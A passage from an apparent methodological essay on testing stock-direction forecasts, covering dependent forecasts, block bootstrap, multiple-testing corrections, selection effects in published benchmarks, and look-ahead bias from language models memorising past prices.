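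The two significant results are also implausibly large. Moirai's MAE on Google was 23% lower than that of the zero forecast. If the errors follow a bell curve, that implies an R² of about 40% and, by the arcsine law, a directional accuracy of 72%. Chronos's MAE on Amazon was 8.6% lower, which implies an accuracy of about 63% by the same calculation. According to the study, R² for daily stock returns is typically below 1%.

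The published tables suggest a possible reason. On Apple's log returns, TimesFM has an MAE of 1.04% and does 2.9% worse than the zero forecast, while Chronos has an MAE of 1.21% and does 0.5% better. These figures imply that the zero forecast's own error was about 1.01% in the TimesFM comparison and 1.21% in the Chronos comparison, but it would be the same in both if the models had been scored on the same days. The simplest explanation is that the researchers scored them on different sets of days. If so, the rankings partly reflect which models were scored on calmer days, when every model's errors are smaller.

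A Diebold–Mariano test against the zero forecast can still be valid for one model if both forecasts cover the same days. But the test can't rule out a data error as the cause of the difference, and a 23% improvement in daily return forecasts needs to be checked for such errors before anyone interprets the p-value. The study doesn't report directional accuracy, so readers can't use the directional tests to check whether the models also predicted 72% or 63% of the signs correctly.

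## When forecasts are not independent

The tests in the previous section treat forecasts as independent, like coin tosses, but stock forecasts rarely are. If a model predicts "up" for 100 stocks on the day of a market crash, it will be wrong about nearly all of them for the same reason, and the tests will count each miss separately. This dependence doesn't bias the hit rate, but it makes the rate vary much more by chance than it would with the same number of independent forecasts. The usual standard error is then too small, and the p-values are too low.

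### Many stocks on one day

Suppose a model forecasts $m$ stocks on each of several days, for $n$ forecasts in total. Each hit-or-miss score has a variance of $v$, and any two scores from the same day have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of one day's total is $mv$ from the scores themselves plus $\rho v$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of stocks. If different days are independent, the variance of the overall hit rate is

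$$\frac{v}{n}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

Independent forecasts would give $v/n$. The record therefore carries as much information as a smaller number of independent forecasts, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 100 stocks are forecast each day for 20 days, and correct forecasts for any two stocks on the same day have a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 forecasts are equivalent to about 183 independent ones (2,000 divided by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9). The standard error of the hit rate rises from 1.1 to 3.7 percentage points, so the hit rate has to reach about 56.1%, instead of 51.8%, to be significant at the one-sided 5% level. A forecaster with no skill would reach 51.8% about 31% of the time.

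| Correlation between hits on the same day | Effective sample size (2,000 forecasts, 20 days) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 1,005 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 336 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 183 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 20 | 11.2 |

With 100 stocks, even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in the data, roughly halves the effective sample size. Adding stocks doesn't help much, because as the number of stocks $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of days divided by $\rho$. With 20 days and $\rho = 0.1$, that limit is 200, and going from 100 stocks to 500 raises the effective sample size only from 183 to 196. Doubling the number of days doubles it.

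The correlation between hits depends on the forecasts as well as on the market. If rises and falls are equally common and the forecasts contain no information, the correlation between the hits on two stocks is the correlation between the signs of their returns, multiplied by the difference between the share of days on which the two calls agree and the share on which they disagree. Two stocks whose returns have a correlation of 0.3, a plausible figure for large companies, have signs with a correlation of 0.19 if returns follow a bell curve. If the model always makes the same call for both, their hits also have a correlation of 0.19. If the calls agree three quarters of the time, the figure is about 0.1. If a model calls half the stocks up and half down every day, the correlation between its hits is close to zero, so its forecasts provide nearly as much evidence as the same number of independent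 forecasts.

The language models in *PriceSeer* forecast 110 stocks over a single stretch of a few days. With a correlation of 0.1, those forecasts count as about nine independent ones. The standard error is then 16 percentage points, so the best score of 70% is only 1.2 standard errors above a coin flip. The large study of next-day direction by Rahimikia and colleagues has 18.14 million forecasts, which would count as about 58,000 independent ones at the same correlation. Its standard error would be 0.2 points, compared with 0.01 if all the forecasts were independent. Small gaps between models are therefore less certain than they look, but the averages are still fairly precise because the study covers 23 years of trading days.

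### Overlapping horizons

A model that forecasts one stock over the next 20 trading days, every trading day for a year, makes 250 forecasts. Forecasts made on consecutive days have 19 of their 20 days in common. If daily returns are independent, the correlation between two 20-day returns that start $j$ days apart is $1-j/20$, so returns that start ten days apart still have a correlation of 0.5.

The simple remedy is to count only windows that don't overlap, and 250 days contain 12 of them. Coin-flip guesses would get nine or more of the 12 right 7.3% of the time and ten or more right 1.9% of the time, so a forecaster needs ten correct, or 83%, for a significant result at the one-sided 5% level.

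Counting this way is slightly too strict, because overlapping forecasts do add some information. A general formula for forecasts made one after another is

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{j}\rho_j}$$

where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between hits $j$ forecasts apart. For a model that makes the same call every day, the denominator at a 20-day horizon is about 14.6, so the 250 forecasts count for about 17 instead of 12. A model that often changes its mind gets a higher count. Few researchers know these correlations well enough to rely on them, and the number of separate windows is a safe default.

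The non-overlapping count is needed only for the standard error. Computing the hit rate over all the forecasts avoids choosing among the 20 possible start days for a set of separate windows. Each start day gives a somewhat different hit rate, and a researcher who reports the best of the 20 is choosing a lucky result.

At long horizons, a test period may contain very few non-overlapping forecast windows. Mostafa and colleagues reported a 97.6% hit rate at a horizon of 365 trading days, using data that began in 2010 and a test period that ended in June 2016. Even if they had tested on that whole span, it would have held only four such windows per stock.

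The effects of overlap and shared market moves also compound. A model that forecasts 100 stocks 20 days ahead, every day for a year, makes 25,000 forecasts. Only 1,200 of them fit into the year's 12 non-overlapping windows, and with a correlation of 0.1 between stocks, those 1,200 are equivalent to about 110 independent forecasts.

### Runs in the forecasts and in the market

Next-day forecasts don't overlap, but they can still depend on each other if both the calls and the market's direction come in runs. Statisticians call this serial correlation, the correlation of a series with its own past. Biermann (2019), in *Contingency Tests under Autocorrelation*, gives a formula from Simon Tavaré for its effect on the chi-squared test of independence. Let $\lambda$ be the correlation between one day's call and the next day's, and $\mu$ the same for the market's actual direction. If each sign depends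 on the past only through the previous one, serial correlation multiplies the chi-squared statistic by

$$\frac{1+\lambda\mu}{1-\lambda\mu}$$

on average. With two directions, this statistic is the square of the Pesaran–Timmermann statistic, so dividing the number of forecasts by the same factor gives the effective sample size.

The formula depends on the product of the two correlations, so runs in only one of the series don't reduce the effective number of forecasts. Suppose a model rarely changes its call, with $\lambda=0.9$, but the market's daily direction has a correlation of only 0.02 with the previous day's. The factor is then a negligible 1.04. If both correlations are 0.8, the factor is 4.6, and 250 forecasts are equivalent to only 55 independent ones. Next-day stock direction is close to the first case, but the directions of interest rates, economic data and overlapping returns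 are often more strongly correlated from one period to the next.

Biermann reports a simulation in which only one of the two series has runs, yet Fisher's exact test still rejects the null hypothesis far too often. This conflicts with the formula, since Fisher's test remains exact when one of the series is independent over time. Most likely, both simulated series had runs.

### Adding lags to the test

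Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables*, which a journal published in 2009, adapted their own test to handle runs. They start by rewriting it as a regression. Let $y_t$ be 1 if the price rose on day $t$ and 0 if it fell, and let $x_t$ be 1 for an "up" call and 0 for a "down" call:

$$y_t=\alpha+\beta x_t+u_t$$

The slope $\beta$ is the share of rises after "up" calls minus the share after "down" calls, which is 0.125 in the 250-day worked example. The t-statistic for $\beta$, its estimate divided by its standard error, is almost the same as the original test statistic.

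Runs in the market's direction appear in this regression as errors $u_t$ that are correlated from day to day. The remedy is to add the previous day's outcome and call:

$$y_t=\alpha+\beta x_t+\gamma y_{t-1}+\delta x_{t-1}+u_t$$

Now $\beta$ measures whether today's call adds anything to what yesterday's outcome and call predict. Longer runs need more lags. Pesaran and Timmermann also recommend standard errors that allow for any correlation that remains after the lags are included.

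The simulations checked the tests at the 5% level, using 2,000 records per setting in which the forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes. "Persistence" is the correlation between each value of the simulated series and the one before it, measured before the series is reduced to ups and downs.

| Persistence | Observations | Standard test rejects | Test with lags rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6.8% | 6.0% |
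| 0 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 23.5% | 5.8% |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 24.6% | 5.6% |

At a persistence of 0.8, the standard test wrongly finds skill about a quarter of the time, and a longer record doesn't fix this. The effective-sample-size formula gives nearly the same rate. If the forecasts are as persistent as the outcomes, the correlations between signs reduce the effective sample size by a factor of 2.7, which implies a rejection rate of 23%.

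Adding lags corrects the test's error rate but can't recover the information lost to persistence. With 500 observations and a modest real relationship between forecasts and outcomes (a correlation of 0.2 between the random shocks to the two series), the test with lags detected the relationship 82% of the time when there was no persistence, but only 43% of the time when persistence was 0.8.

Pesaran and Timmermann also tested whether professional forecasts of US economic growth identified the range in which growth would fall. For forecasts of the current year between 1992 and 2005, the standard tests gave strong evidence of skill whether growth was divided into two, three or four ranges. The corrected tests gave solid evidence only with four ranges, and they gave no evidence of skill in forecasts of the following year.

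The test with lags works poorly for overlapping horizons. Yesterday's 20-day outcome shares 19 days with today's, so controlling for it removes most of what a good forecast could explain. Yesterday's outcome was also not yet known when the model made today's forecast.

Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2014), in *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation*, also found in simulations that the chi-squared test, Fisher's exact test and the Pesaran–Timmermann test rejected true null hypotheses much too often under serial correlation. Fisher's test is affected because it is exact only when observations are independent. They propose a bootstrap, which estimates how much a statistic varies by recalculating it on many random resamples of the data, and apply it to forecasts of stock returns and of Euribor, a euro interest rate.

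A simpler correction is to rescale the chi-squared statistic. Elsinger's *Serial Correlation in Contingency Tables* finds that this works reasonably well, both when each value depends on the previous one and when the dependence stops after a fixed number of periods, as it does with overlapping windows. *Assessing the accuracy of directional forecasts* (Bürgi, 2025) introduces a test designed for short records with serial dependence. In simulations, it had a better trade-off than existing tests between false positives and missed skill. The paper then applies the new method to euro–dollar forecasts from the ifo Institute's survey of economists. The forecasts were accurate and profitable in some cases, but they didn't beat a simple time-series model.

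### Predictors that change slowly

Tests of a predictor can go wrong even when the market's direction has no runs. Many popular predictors, such as the dividend yield, change slowly. The dividend yield is also calculated from the price, so it usually falls in months when stocks rise. *(When) Do persistent predictors predict stock returns directionally?* shows how this combination makes a logistic regression of direction on the predictor misleading.

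The working paper simulated 100,000 samples of 1,000 periods in which the direction of returns was a coin flip. The predictor was nearly a random walk, and its shocks had a correlation of −0.9 with returns. The t-statistics should have followed a bell curve centred on zero but were clearly off-centre, so the usual thresholds give false positives too often. The shift was smaller at a correlation of −0.5 and disappeared at zero. It also shrank when the predictor returned to its average faster.

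Out-of-sample hit rates can have a similar problem in short records. The Pesaran–Timmermann test compares each directional forecast with the model's average forecast over the whole test period, which includes forecasts made after earlier outcomes were known. If a model starts forecasting declines more often after prices rise and continues to do so for months, this comparison biases the statistic upward.

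As a remedy, the working paper replaces the slow-moving predictor with a less persistent one built from the same data, then runs the test over a rolling window. It sets the p-value with a bootstrap that accounts for the higher odds of a striking result arising by chance when many windows are tested. For monthly S&P 500 returns, the dividend yield, the term spread (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates) and several other predictors forecast direction only in limited periods, mostly between 1940 and 1980. Daily data on 25 Dow Jones stocks also showed periods of predictability, but they were scattered without a clear pattern, so a trader would have struggled to know when to rely on them.

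### Averaging by date

The most practical correction for many stocks on one day is to calculate the hit rate for each date and treat those daily rates as the data. This doesn't require an estimate of $\rho$. In the example with 100 stocks and 20 days, the daily hit rate would have a standard deviation of 5 points if the forecasts were independent, but 16.5 points with a correlation of 0.1. Dividing 16.5 by the square root of 20 gives the correct standard error, 3.7 points. Because 20 dates give only a rough estimate of the daily variation, the one-sided threshold should be 1.73 standard errors instead of 1.645.

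Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds*, used this method on forecast errors. A convertible bond is a bond that its holder can exchange for shares in the company. The test period ran from July 2024 to December 2025 and contained 29,514 forecasts for 90 bonds, but only 367 trading days. The researchers compared neural networks with the no-change forecast in three steps:

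1. For each date, they calculated the squared error of the no-change forecast minus that of the network and averaged this difference over all bonds.
2. They averaged the daily differences over the 367 dates, weighting each date by its number of bonds so that every forecast counted equally.
3. They calculated the standard error from the variation between dates. The Newey–West method, which they used for this, adds the covariances between dates up to five days apart, with smaller weights for larger gaps.

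The no-change forecast had an RMSE of 2.3577 yuan, against 2.3619 for the small network and 2.3645 for the large one. These differences were not statistically significant, with p-values of 0.45 and 0.25. Weighting every date equally gave similar p-values, 0.42 and 0.22.

Zhong and colleagues didn't apply the method to directional accuracy, and they give no intervals for it. The small network scored 50.53% and the large one 49.57%, while always predicting a rise would have scored 52.07%. The small network predicted a fall 63.7% of the time. If its other calls were all "up", random calls in the same proportions would have scored 49.2%, so the network was 1.3 points above chance. The choice of method for testing this difference could matter a lot. Treating the 29,514 forecasts as independent gives a Pesaran–Timmermann statistic of 4.6, with a p-value of about two in a million. Assuming about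 80 bonds a day and a correlation of 0.1 within each day, the statistic falls to 1.5 and the p-value rises to 0.06. The true correlation could be higher or lower, and anyone could calculate it from the individual forecasts in the replication package.

### The block bootstrap

Averaging by date takes care of shared market moves, but dates can also depend on each other. The block bootstrap handles both kinds of dependence by resampling stretches of consecutive dates. For directional accuracy, it works like this:

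1. Group all forecasts by date, so that a date always enters or leaves the sample as a whole.
2. Choose a block length, say ten trading days. It should be at least as long as the forecast horizon, and longer if the dependence lasts longer.
3. Pick a starting date at random and copy that date and the next nine, with every stock on them.
4. Repeat the previous step, allowing the same dates to come up again, until the new sample is as long as the original. For 367 dates, this takes 37 blocks, with the last one cut short.
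5. Calculate the hit rate, or the excess accuracy, on the new sample.
6. Repeat the whole process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

Keeping the dates in a block together preserves the dependence between them. Zhong and colleagues drew 5,000 samples with ten-day blocks, using a "circular" version in which a block that reaches the last date continues from the first, so every date has the same chance of appearing. In each sample, they summed each forecast's squared errors and recalculated the ratio of the two sums, instead of averaging daily ratios.

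For the small network, the 95% interval for the change in MSE ran from 1.3% worse than the no-change forecast to 0.6% better. Block lengths of 5, 10 and 20 days gave nearly identical intervals, so the dependence between dates was probably weak. If an interval keeps widening as the blocks get longer, the blocks are probably still too short.

A bootstrap can also produce a p-value for a directional test. Liu and colleagues resample blocks of paired forecasts and returns, which preserves any real relationship between the two. They therefore subtract the original statistic from each resampled one to measure how much the statistic varies around its own average. The p-value is the share of these differences that are larger than the original statistic.

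Using blocks of five periods raised the Pesaran–Timmermann test's chance of detecting weak predictability from 7% to 15% for 150 forecasts and from 29% to 40% for 900. The Anatolyev–Gerko test's chance rose from 9% to 18% for 150 forecasts and from 40% to 53% for 900. When volatility changed over time, using blocks also reduced the Anatolyev–Gerko test's false-positive rate from 8.3% to 5.1% for 150 forecasts.

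Resampling in blocks contributed little to the improvement. With blocks of a single period, which preserve no dependence, the Pesaran–Timmermann test detected the predictability 12% and 38% of the time. The simulated returns barely depended on their own past, so longer blocks had little serial dependence to preserve. These simulations are good evidence that a bootstrap improves the test in short records, but they don't show how well it works when serial correlation is strong.

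### When only a few periods exist

Correcting for dependence between forecasts does not increase the number of independent periods. If the data cover three separate periods and the forecaster beats the benchmark in all of them, a test that uses only the number of winning periods can't give a p-value below 1/8, however many forecasts each period contains. The same limit applies to three disagreements in McNemar's test.

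The block bootstrap can be misleading here because it produces an interval however few blocks there are. With three blocks, there are 27 equally likely ways to draw three of them. One of the 27 draws the worst block three times, and another does the same with the best block. Each accounts for 3.7% of the samples, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts from each end, so the interval runs from the worst period's result to the best one's. That range misses the true value whenever all three periods fall on the same side of it, which happens a quarter of the time if results vary symmetrically. The 95% interval then covers the true value only 75% of the time, and drawing 5,000 samples instead of 500 doesn't change this.

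A t-test on the three period averages has the right error rate if the averages are normally distributed, but one-sided significance at the 5% level requires a gap of 2.9 standard errors, and few real edges are that large. Cheung's tests of the adapted TimesFM model had this problem at 128 days.

Coroneo and Iacone (2025) point out that the difference in loss between a forecast and a naive benchmark can be strongly correlated over time, even when the forecast errors are not. A block length or number of lags that suits the errors may therefore be too small for the comparison.

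Corrections for dependence also assume that the test period resembles later periods. In the second half of 2024, both networks that Zhong and colleagues tested beat the no-change forecast by about 0.5% in MSE over nearly 11,000 forecasts, but the intervals included zero. Both networks did worse than no change in each half of 2025. For the large network in the second half of 2025, the two corrections gave different results, with a bootstrap interval entirely below zero but a Newey–West p-value of 0.07. That half-year had 125 dates, or about a dozen ten-day blocks.

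The bootstrap intervals in that study are also conditional on the networks as trained. Retraining them on a different period would give different forecasts, and resampling the test dates doesn't capture that variation.

The remaining option is to test over more years. A walk-forward test of a small model can cover decades, as Rahimikia and colleagues' test did. This is much harder for a large language model, because its training text probably describes what happened to prices in those years. The test by Guo and colleagues covers only three periods.

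## How selection inflates the reported figure

A significance test assumes that a researcher chose one forecast in advance and then scored it. Published figures are often the best of many attempts, and the best score is partly the result of luck.

### The best of twenty models without skill

Suppose 20 models with no skill each forecast a stock's direction on 60 days, and their hits are independent. Each model's expected score is 50%, with a standard error of 6.5 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best model should score about 62%.

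A single model without skill gets at least 36 of 60 right, or 60%, with a probability of 7.75%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

$$1-(1-0.0775)^{20}=0.80$$

The table extends the calculation to other numbers of models.

| Models tried | Expected best score, 60 days | Expected best score, 250 days | Chance that at least one passes a one-sided 5% test, 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
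| 5 | 57.5% | 53.7% | 21% |
| 20 | 62.0% | 55.9% | 61% |
| 100 | 66.1% | 57.9% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 70.6% | 60.2% | nearly 100% |

The best score grows slowly with the number of models tried, so a rough count is enough to judge a published figure. A longer test period usually reduces the inflation more than trying fewer models does. If none of the models has any skill, the best-scoring one has an expected accuracy of 50% on 60 new days.

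The highest score is also a poor guide to which model has skill. If one of the 20 models has a true accuracy of 53% and the rest have no skill, the skilled model comes first only about 11% of the time over 60 days and about 20% over 250 days.

Models trained on the same data tend to make similar forecasts, which reduces the inflation. If the hits of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected lead of the best model is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 models should score 58.5% over 60 days.

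Zheng simulated the same problem with trading strategies. Each run picked the strategy with the best risk-adjusted return over 322 days from 40 candidates, five of which had a real edge. When the real edge was worth 10% a year, 59% of the picks were strategies with no edge, compared with 24% at 20% a year and 1% at 40%. Picking at random would have chosen a strategy with no edge 87.5% of the time, so the search helped, but it was still unreliable when the real edge was small.

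Zheng also tried accepting a winner only if it met four further criteria, one of which accounted for the 40 attempts. At the weakest setting, this procedure accepted a strategy in only 1.7% of 400 runs, and about three of those seven strategies were false. At the second-weakest setting, it accepted a strategy in only 4.7% of 400 runs, but none of those roughly 19 strategies was false.

### Where the extra attempts come from

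Few papers report trying 100 models, but three model designs, five random seeds, six training checkpoints and four horizons make 360 combinations.

A random seed sets a neural network's starting weights and other random parts of its training. Networks that differ only in their seeds make similar forecasts, so reporting the best of five inflates accuracy less than it would with five unrelated models. If the networks' hits have a correlation of 0.5, picking the best seed still adds about 5 percentage points in a 60-day test, or 2.6 in a 250-day test. Reporting the average over all seeds avoids this inflation.

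A researcher who stops training when accuracy on the test data peaks has used the test data to choose the model. Guo and colleagues, who trained language models to forecast stocks, published an 8-billion-parameter model's scores at six checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The score rose at every checkpoint, from 40.7 to 47.0, and they reported the last one. A rival training method peaked at 41.6 and ended at 41.4, and they reported the 41.4. Reporting the peak would have added only 0.2 points here, but the difference could be several points in a short test.

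Each extra forecast horizon or scoring rule gives a researcher another chance at a high score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 70% hit rate in the PriceSeer benchmark was the best of 18 scores, from six models at three horizons. The ten forecasts in the first section scored from 33% to 80% depending on the rule, and a researcher could easily choose a favourable rule without meaning to.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses Gelman and Loken's phrase "garden of forking paths" for a related problem. When researchers choose the metric, cutoff or subset after seeing the data, the effective number of tests is much larger than the number they report. This can happen even if they ran only one analysis, because different data would have led them to a different one.

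### The choice of stock and of threshold

*A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, Chen's study of SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, documents unusually well how SPY compares with other securities it could have selected. The study also applied one of its models, XGBoost, to 541 US stocks and funds. SPY ranked fourth for forecasts of the closing price, scoring 415 on a summary of accuracy across many confidence thresholds, while the median stock scored 350.

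SPY ranked 540th for forecasts of the day's high and 513th for forecasts of the low. Chen concentrated on the closing price, partly because SPY was unrepresentative on the high and low. Chen calls SPY a favourable case and warns that the results may overstate how predictable an average stock is.

Chance alone can produce a large gap between the top of such a list and the middle. If 541 independent stocks were all equally unpredictable and each had an 800-day test, the fourth-best would score about 54.4%. Real stocks move together, which would reduce the gap. Selection probably explains little of the reported 71% accuracy, though, since the models were given the day's opening price before forecasting the close.

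The same study shows what happens when a researcher scores only the forecasts of large moves.

| Smallest predicted move included | Forecasts left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 799 | 58.4% |
| 0.5% | 420 | 61.9% |
| 1.0% | 154 | 72.7% |
| 1.5% | 54 | 79.6% |
| 2.0% | 20 | 90.0% |
| 2.5% | 10 | 90.0% |
| 3.0% | 5 | 100% |
| 3.5% | 3 | 100% |

Accuracy normally rises somewhat with the threshold when a forecast contains real information. The increase to 72.7% is based on 154 forecasts and is hard to attribute to luck. The last rows provide almost no evidence. For three hits out of three, the Wilson interval is 44% to 100%, and a model with no skill would reach 80% at one or more of the last four thresholds about 23% of the time. Chen gives the number of forecasts for every threshold and calls the 90% and 100% figures descriptive only.

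### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

If a researcher runs 60 independent tests at the 5% level and none of the models has skill, about three of the tests will look significant, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) points out. Two standard corrections deal with this.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 models, each needs a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The chance that any model passes by luck is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent, because it can't exceed the sum of the 20 separate chances. Over 60 days, a model needs 42 hits (70%) instead of 37, and over 250 days it needs 148 (59.2%) instead of 139.

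The higher threshold greatly reduces the test's power. A forecaster with a true accuracy of 53% passes a one-year test 22% of the time without the correction and 3% of the time with it. Detecting that forecaster with 80% probability takes about 3,700 daily forecasts, or 15 years, instead of 1,700.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those called significant. With $m$ tests, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $r$ with

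$$\frac{\alpha r}{m}$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen rate, such as 5%. The researcher finds the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit and calls that result and every smaller p-value significant.

The p-values of models without skill spread evenly between 0 and 1, so at most about $mp$ of them should fall below a value $p$. If $r$ results in total fall below $p$, the false share is roughly $mp/r$. Keeping this share below $\alpha$ requires $p$ to be below $\alpha r/m$, which gives the limit.

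The table applies both corrections to the seven smallest of ten invented p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.200 | 0.005 | 0.035 |

Six results are significant without a correction, one with Bonferroni and four with Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg counts the second result, although its p-value is above its own limit, because the fourth result's p-value is within its limit. This method suits choosing which of many models or stocks deserve further study. Bonferroni is better for a claim about a single winner because it limits the chance of any false positive.

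Benjamini–Hochberg also needs assumptions about how the tests are related. Dobriban (2026) proved in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* that the false discovery rate can exceed the chosen level when two-sided tests are correlated. The procedure remains valid for independent tests and for a certain kind of positive dependence. One-sided tests of models that tend to be right on the same days should roughly meet the positive-dependence condition.

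The Bonferroni correction remains valid when tests are correlated, but it becomes too strict. *The Bounce Has No Direction* (2026), a study of stock returns at seven horizons, uses a threshold of 0.05/7, or 0.0071, and notes that this is conservative because results at neighbouring horizons are correlated. White's Reality Check, which Zheng lists among the standard tools, avoids this problem. It resamples the test days many times, using the same days for every model, to measure how large a lead the best model gets by chance. The test requires the forecasts of every model tried, including the discarded ones.

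Every correction for multiple tests depends on an honest count of the tests researchers actually ran, and they can't choose that count after seeing which results pass. *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting* (2026) rechecked six published p-values for links between two stock-market factors, company size and cheapness. The original analysis divided a 1% significance level by 30 tests, which gave a limit of 0.00033, and two results passed, with p-values of 0.00019 and 0.00002. If the true number of tests was 90, the limit falls to 0.00011 and only the second result passes.

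### A test fixed in advance

The best protection is to choose the model on one stretch of data and score it once on another. A researcher can try 20 models on 60 validation days, pick the best and test only that one on the next 60 days. If the chosen model has no skill, it passes the second test 4.6% of the time, however many models were tried. The second test therefore needs no correction for the number of models, and the model passes with 37 hits instead of 42.

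This works only if the researcher also fixes in advance the stocks, horizon, dates, confidence threshold, treatment of unchanged prices, baseline and significance test. Cheung did this for one comparison in the TimesFM study, and the result went against the more elaborate models. Changing the model after a failed test and retesting it on the same days turns the test data into validation data.

Even a careful researcher's results can be inflated by other people's selection, because thousands of studies have used the same price histories. Zheng cites McLean and Pontiff, who studied 97 published predictors of stock returns and found that the returns from using them were 26% lower outside the original sample period and 58% lower after publication. The first drop is a rough estimate of how much selection had inflated the original results, while the second also includes the effect of investors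 trading on the published predictors.

### An accuracy of 78.3% on selected tasks

Researchers can also choose which forecasts to count. Guo and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter language model that had a directional accuracy of 78.3% on 396 test tasks. GLM-5.3, which they tested without further training, scored 81.6%. A simple momentum rule scored 60.0% on the same tasks, far above the accuracy found in large studies of stock direction.

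Each task consists of a stock, a date and a horizon. Guo and colleagues kept a task only if the evidence available on that date supported the price move that followed. The outcome therefore affected which tasks they kept, although the forecasting model never saw the outcome. They applied the same screen to the training and validation tasks.

A screen that keeps only the tasks where the evidence matches the outcome can inflate accuracy even when the evidence has no predictive value. Suppose such evidence points up or down on 412 tasks and matches the outcome on about 206 of them, which the screen keeps. A model that reads the evidence the same way as the screen 78% of the time will score 78% on the kept tasks, 22% on the rejected ones, and 50% on all 412.

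Guo and colleagues say in their abstract that the scores describe selected tasks, and in their limitations section that the screen favours cases where the evidence agrees with the outcome. They also tested the models on all 412 candidate tasks from the last period, March to June 2026, of which 130 had passed the screen. They conclude that the ranking of models on selected tasks carries over only partly to the full set.

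The only score published for this check combines direction and size, out of 100. The last column of the table gives the score on the 282 rejected tasks, inferred from the other two columns.

| Forecaster | 130 selected tasks | All 412 candidates | 282 rejected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B model | 54.2 | 35.2 | 26.4 |
| Trained 8B model | 46.5 | 25.9 | 16.4 |
| Momentum rule | 42.5 | 28.3 | 21.8 |
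| GPT-5.6 | 38.6 | 26.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.2 | 25.3 | 20.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.1 | 19.3 | 15.2 |

On the full set, scores fell by 35% and 44% for the two trained models and by 30% to 33% for the other four. The first two had learned from tasks that passed the same kind of screen, so they may have partly learned which interpretation of the evidence tends to pass it. Consistent with this, in another comparison the 8B model scored 40.7 on the selected test tasks after training on screened examples and 34.4 after training on unscreened ones.

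Directional accuracy can't be calculated from the joint score on all candidates alone. On the 396 selected tasks, the trained 30B model's forecasts scored 69.8 out of 100 for agreement with the size of the actual move when the direction was right. If that also held for all 412 candidates, the joint score of 35.2 would mean a directional accuracy of about 50%; if the size score fell to 60, accuracy would be about 59%. The model still beat every other forecaster on the full set, which is some evidence of skill, but the reported 78.3% can't be read as its accuracy on an ordinary stock.

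The frontier models in this study may also have read about some of the test outcomes during training. Companies released these models between June and August 2026, after many of the outcomes were already public. Their scores fell by roughly 15 to 45 points between the first test period, which began in May 2025, and the last, while the momentum rule stayed near 42. The trained models, built on a model from April 2025, lost only 2 to 3 points. We would expect this pattern if the frontier models had seen the earlier outcomes, though Guo and colleagues present the drop as a weakness of the models.

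### Models that remember past prices

Look-ahead bias occurs when a forecast uses information from after its date. It is hard to avoid with language models because their training text includes news and price data from the years researchers want to test them on. A model asked to forecast a stock's movement in 2020 may instead reproduce the actual movement from its training text.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o only the date and asked for the S&P 500's closing level on each trading day since 1990. They then checked whether the recalled levels moved in the right direction from one day to the next. Directional accuracy was 80.6% for the 8,488 days before October 2023, when the model's training data end. It was 45.7% for 292 days after that, which is within the range of chance.

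The model recalled prices best for large companies, whose stocks most studies use. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also asked the model for month-end prices of individual companies over roughly the last ten years before its cutoff. It got the direction right 79.5% of the time for the largest fifth of companies and 48.6% for the smallest fifth.

Telling the model to ignore anything it knew from after the previous day didn't solve the problem, since its accuracy on the S&P 500 before the cutoff was still 69.6%. Hiding names and dates also failed in many cases. GPT-4o identified the company from every anonymised Apple, Meta and Microsoft earnings call. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a model's answers about its training years can't be used to tell skill from memory. A poor forecast doesn't show that the model avoided using its memory either, because it may be imitating what a forecaster would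 have said at the time.

*Profit Mirage* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 on 2,000 questions about market events from January 2022 to June 2023. The models did best on questions about how stocks reacted to specific events, which is the knowledge that would help most with a news-based forecast. *DatedGPT* (2026) measured the effect of look-ahead on profits by comparing models trained on later text with models that were not. For the study's own model, look-ahead raised a portfolio's average return from 0.283% to 0.330%.

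### Detecting look-ahead bias

A researcher who can't retrain a model can still test whether memory contributes to its forecasts. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, start from the idea that a contaminated forecast has two parts:

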